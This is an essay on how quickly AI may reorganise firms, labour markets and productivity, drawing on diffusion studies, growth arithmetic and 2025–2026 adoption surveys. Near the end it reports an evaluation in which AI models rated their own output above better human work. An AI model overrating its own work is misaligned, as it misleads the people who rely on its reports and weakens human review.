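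Kapoor and colleagues still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. But they criticise treating existing organisations and professions as "fixed points" to which technology must adapt. Clinical trials, for example, may limit how fast AI can produce new medicines, and they want to know how regulators could make trials faster. So even the leading proponents of the view that change will be slow don't think forecasters should assume institutions will stay the same for long.

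Narayanan and Kapoor are also reluctant to forecast new institutions. When the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. They mention Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, who published predictions in 2021 about the years up to 2026. He was remarkably accurate about the technology, but he has acknowledged that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

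The core of their thesis is that AI affects society when people use it, not when engineers develop it, which they acknowledge is almost a tautology. That would be true whether change took three years or sixty, so their estimate of decades is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Henry Farrell and his co-authors, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, are even more doubtful about prediction. They call AI a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relationships between people, and compare it to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which also work by discarding detail. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, an official form reduces a household to a few boxes, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text. Farrell and his co-authors expect AI to strengthen some of the older systems, reshape others and replace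 others. They think nobody can predict the results, but researchers can study them as they appear.

They also describe such models as poor at anything genuinely new, which AI's recent mathematical proofs contradict, but their argument about institutions doesn't depend on that claim. The argument doesn't show that institutions will change slowly, because in the history they describe, markets and bureaucracies absorbed older, more personal ways of organising life. It does suggest that AI will work through existing institutions for some time, even while it changes them.

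### How long earlier technologies took

The most widely used measurements of delay come from Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. Using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, they found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. A 2008 draft put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. More than half of the variation was between technologies and less than a fifth was between countries. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones throughout the period, including before computers.

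Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, but it falls from 50 years for the period before 1950 to 15 years for the period after 2000. Part of this fall may be an artifact of the data, because a technology invented in 2005 can't have a 40-year lag in data that end in the 2020s, and countries that have yet to adopt it may be missing from the average.

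Lags of 15 and 45 years from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would end in 2037 and 2067, but neither date is a good forecast of when American companies will reorganise. The averages are too long for the United States because they include many poor countries. They also measure only how long a technology takes to come into use in a country, and by that measure AI has hardly any lag left. Reorganising can take decades more, as it did for factory owners who already had electric motors. Heavy use may also take much longer, since Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced ones.

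### Cunningham's arithmetic

Cunningham grants the sceptics a long delay and argues that it would hardly matter. Suppose that AI able to do every human task doubles the economy's potential output each year. Actual output lags behind with a half-life of 20 years, which means that it closes about 3.5 percent of the gap each year:

$$A_t=A_{t-1}+0.035\,(P_t-A_{t-1})$$

where $P$ is potential output and $A$ is actual output. The rate seems cautious by historical standards. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries converged in their use of a typical technology by about 4 percent a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

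The table starts both kinds of output at 1 and leaves out ordinary growth. The two columns on the right repeat the calculation with potential output growing by 10 percent a year.

| Year | Potential, doubling | Actual | Potential, 10% growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.89 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
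| 5 | 32 | 2.94 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 69.9 | 2.59 | 1.24 |

If potential output doubles every year, actual output almost triples by year 5, although the economy is then using less than a tenth of its potential. Cunningham says output would roughly double every year from then on. That is slightly early, since growth is 56 percent in year 5 and doesn't reach 98 percent until year 10. To hold AI's contribution to 3 percent a year over the first five years, the economy would have to close less than 0.3 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a half-life of about 250 years.

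With potential growing at 10 percent, the same delay leaves little of AI's effect visible in output. Output is 6 percent higher after five years and 24 percent higher after ten, which is average growth of about 2 percent a year. Cunningham's conclusion therefore depends much more on the doubling than on the speed of adoption.

Under his rule, institutions also change faster as the gap grows. In year 5, closing 3.5 percent of the gap adds more output in twelve months than the whole economy produced at the start. Bigger rewards would make companies hurry, but a planning office doesn't handle thirty times as many applications just because each is worth thirty times as much. If such obstacles limited growth to 5 percent a year, output would be only about 26 percent higher after five years.

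The 3.5 percent could instead be the fraction of the remaining economy that becomes able to use AI fully each year, while the rest stays as it was. After five years, 16 percent of the economy would be able to use AI fully. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, total output would be about a third higher if costs in that part of the economy had fallen to one thirty-second of their original level, and 43 percent higher if they had fallen to zero. On this reading, growth can't exceed about 7 percent a year, before counting extra investment, however good AI becomes.

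Cunningham responds that arguments about bottlenecks describe a world in which AI can't yet do everything. That answers arguments about bottlenecks in ability, but not legal ones. If hospitals aren't allowed to use an AI surgeon, surgery remains a bottleneck even if the AI is the best surgeon in the world. Slow institutions could rule out explosive growth and still allow the economy to be transformed well within a working life, since growth of 7 percent a year would roughly quadruple output in twenty years.

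### New firms and closed industries

An economy can reorganise without any existing company changing, if customers move to new ones. The blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that self-improving AI won't make companies adopt it at an accelerating rate. That may be right about existing companies. "Schumpeterian displacement", named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is the replacement of old businesses by new ones.

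While it reorganizes, an old company has to keep serving customers, renegotiate contracts and persuade departments to give up staff. A new company starts without those departments, and its founders can try an arrangement that would fail at most companies. Investors who back many such attempts need only a few to succeed.

New firms start small, however, so their effect appears late. Suppose 3.5 percent of the unreformed old companies in an industry adopt a new way of working each year, while new companies start with 1 percent of the market and double their share every two years. After six years, the new companies have 8 percent of the market, while 19 percent of the old ones have reformed. After twelve years, the new companies have 64 percent of the market, whereas reform alone would have reached 35 percent of the old companies. An observer in year six would probably conclude that the industry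 was changing slowly and mainly from within.

This works only where newcomers are allowed to enter. About one in five American workers needs an occupational licence. Most states bar non-lawyers from owning law firms, though Arizona dropped its ban in 2021. Many states also require a new hospital to prove that the area needs it before it opens. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Air traffic control is even harder to change, because a rival can't manage the same airspace with better software. Tax offices and courts also lack direct rivals, although private arbitrators can take some of the courts' work.

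Software, marketing and online retail could therefore reorganise within a decade, while medicine, law and government wait for legislation. If people then spend a growing share of their income in the protected industries, as the elasticity of 0.5 implies, those industries will increasingly hold back total growth. Patients and voters will also see more clearly what they lose because of the rules, which is probably the strongest pressure for reform.

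### Who uses AI, and how much

Estimates of AI adoption in 2025 and 2026 vary widely depending on what surveys count. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent of Americans used generative AI in May 2026, at work or in private life. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a US Census Bureau survey of businesses from November 2025 to January 2026, which found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

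Most firms that had adopted AI used it narrowly, with 57 percent using it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Employees used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function, so some employees apparently started using AI before their firm did. Firms expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI around the end of 2029.

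Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, says that almost 90 percent of companies use AI but only 6 percent see results, and attributes this to how companies are organised. The Census Bureau puts AI use at 18 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from which companies were surveyed, because the Bureau gives a small restaurant the same weight as a bank. Low returns would fit the history of electric motors and computers, but they would also be expected if AI isn't much use to most of the companies buying it.

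In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) linked a nationally representative American survey to detailed occupations and tasks. Workers across many kinds of work reported using AI, but in most occupations and tasks fewer than half did. People doing nearly the same job often differed in whether they used it, so AI's abilities can't be the only limit on adoption.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reads the evidence more optimistically, arguing that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history and noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that two months is too short for anyone to have changed how they work. Revenue is better evidence, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion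 in August 2025. By the end of November 2026 it was about $50 billion, though Fortune reported that it had barely changed in two months. Even revenue doesn't show whether customers have reorganised or just bought subscriptions.

### Young workers, managers and start-ups

The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. There was no such fall for older workers in the same occupations. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole company, such as a drop in sales.

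It can't remove a cause that affected young programmers in particular. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Companies that cut back after a boom often stop hiring beginners first. Lee adds that causation can also run the other way, because a shortage of workers or rising wages can lead a company to invest in AI.

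*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, across 11 exposed occupations, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either by the end of 2024, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The survey mostly predates AI agents. The Danish result and the preceding one could also both be true if employers kept their existing staff and hired fewer beginners.

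In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year and almost half expected little or no change, but the report found no large job losses in overall employment data. Radiology is a reason not to treat such expectations as facts. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, yet Narayanan's slides show projections of employment in the field growing for decades.

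There is less evidence about changes in company structure. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg write that AI has had no big effect on employment or market structure so far. They also say that start-ups are leaner, organisation charts are flatter, and demand for experienced managers is steady or rising, but they give no measurements of these changes. Gallup found that the average American manager had about 12 direct reports in 2025, up from about 11 in 2024.

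Other causes could explain both trends. In 2024 Amazon told its divisions to raise the ratio of ordinary staff to managers by at least 15 percent, citing bureaucracy, not AI. New American businesses were also getting smaller long before chatbots. Reedy and Litan (2011) reported in *Starting Smaller; Staying Smaller* that new businesses opened with about 7.5 jobs on average in the 1990s and fewer than 5 by around 2010. To attribute today's lean start-ups to AI, researchers would need to show that headcount has fallen faster than that trend, and faster in software than in, say, restaurants.

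### Productivity and the labour share

Experiments show large gains on particular tasks. The Stanford HAI report gives increases of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output. The estimated national gain is much smaller. Narayanan presents a calculation in which generative AI assists with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American work hours and raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Those figures imply a 25 percent gain during the assisted hours, so the small share of hours is enough to explain why the national gain is small.

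In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) notes that American output per hour grew at an annualised 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew only 0.2 percent over the year. That effect doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two figures cover different periods, but both are well below the 3 percent a year of the late 1990s. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour had grown 2.1 percent over the previous year, which is at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the average since the Second World War.

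*The AI Revolution Is Running Ahead of the Workplace* (Rinehart, 2026) concludes that AI matters in narrow categories of work but has yet to transform the economy. That is a fair reading, but if companies are now redesigning their work, the J-curve could be holding measured productivity down. On the other hand, building data centres raises GDP immediately, before anybody knows whether they will be profitable.

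The labour share has moved further. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of American domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the self-employed, so it is lower than the 60 percent in the growth models. The fall is consistent with machines replacing workers, but the share had been drifting down since about 2000, which economists have blamed on globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Most firms still use so little AI that it is unlikely to be the main cause yet.

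### Small teams and tests on real work

The averages may miss much larger time savings on individual projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a widely used programming tool of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

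These savings are impressive, but the setting was favourable. A rewrite has an existing program to copy, so the AI can test whether the new version does the same thing, and nobody had to find out what customers wanted. Anthropic owns Bun and Microsoft owns GitHub, so these were small teams inside large organisations. The savings are good evidence that a project needs fewer people, but not that a company does, since a company might take on more projects instead.

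In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which its staff gave six recent models untidy tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

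They also rated their own output above better work by people. This matters more to organisations than the average scores, because a company can't remove its human reviewers if the AI can't identify the better version. The tasks came from a single research group with high standards, and many employers would accept 82 percent at a small fraction of a salary. Still, a forecaster who inferred from the benchmark index that the two models could do the same jobs would have been wrong by 17 percentage points.

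### Readings that would settle the matter

The evidence to December 2026 suggests that most organisations are changing slowly, with faster change in software and entry-level hiring. Because AI agents were new during this period, the evidence is more informative about chatbots than about agents. The table lists thresholds, chosen by judgement, for what would support slow or fast change by the end of 2028.

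| Measure, United States | Latest reading | Favours slow change | Favours rapid reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function | 18%, mostly in a few functions | Below 35%, still in a few functions | Above 50%, most in more than three functions |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.1% over a year | About 2% a year or less | Above 3.5% for two years, outside data-centre construction too |
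| Young workers in exposed jobs | 13% relative fall by mid-2025 | The gap narrows as hiring recovers | The gap widens and reaches experienced staff |
| New firms in exposed industries | No good figures | Their share of sales stays flat | Their share of sales doubles, with fewer staff per dollar |
| Licensed professions | Mostly closed to AI providers | Rules stay as they are | Several large states let AI providers in |

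If licensing rules don't change but the other readings are high, reorganisation is happening only in industries that licensing doesn't restrict, and forecasters can keep using today's rules for medicine or law for a while. High adoption with flat productivity would be the hardest result to interpret, because of the J-curve.

Employment figures might show nothing unusual before sudden job losses of the kind that Imas, Koh and Legg modelled, so steady figures offer only limited reassurance. The sales and headcount of young firms would probably give an earlier warning, and statistical offices could collect both from tax records they already hold.
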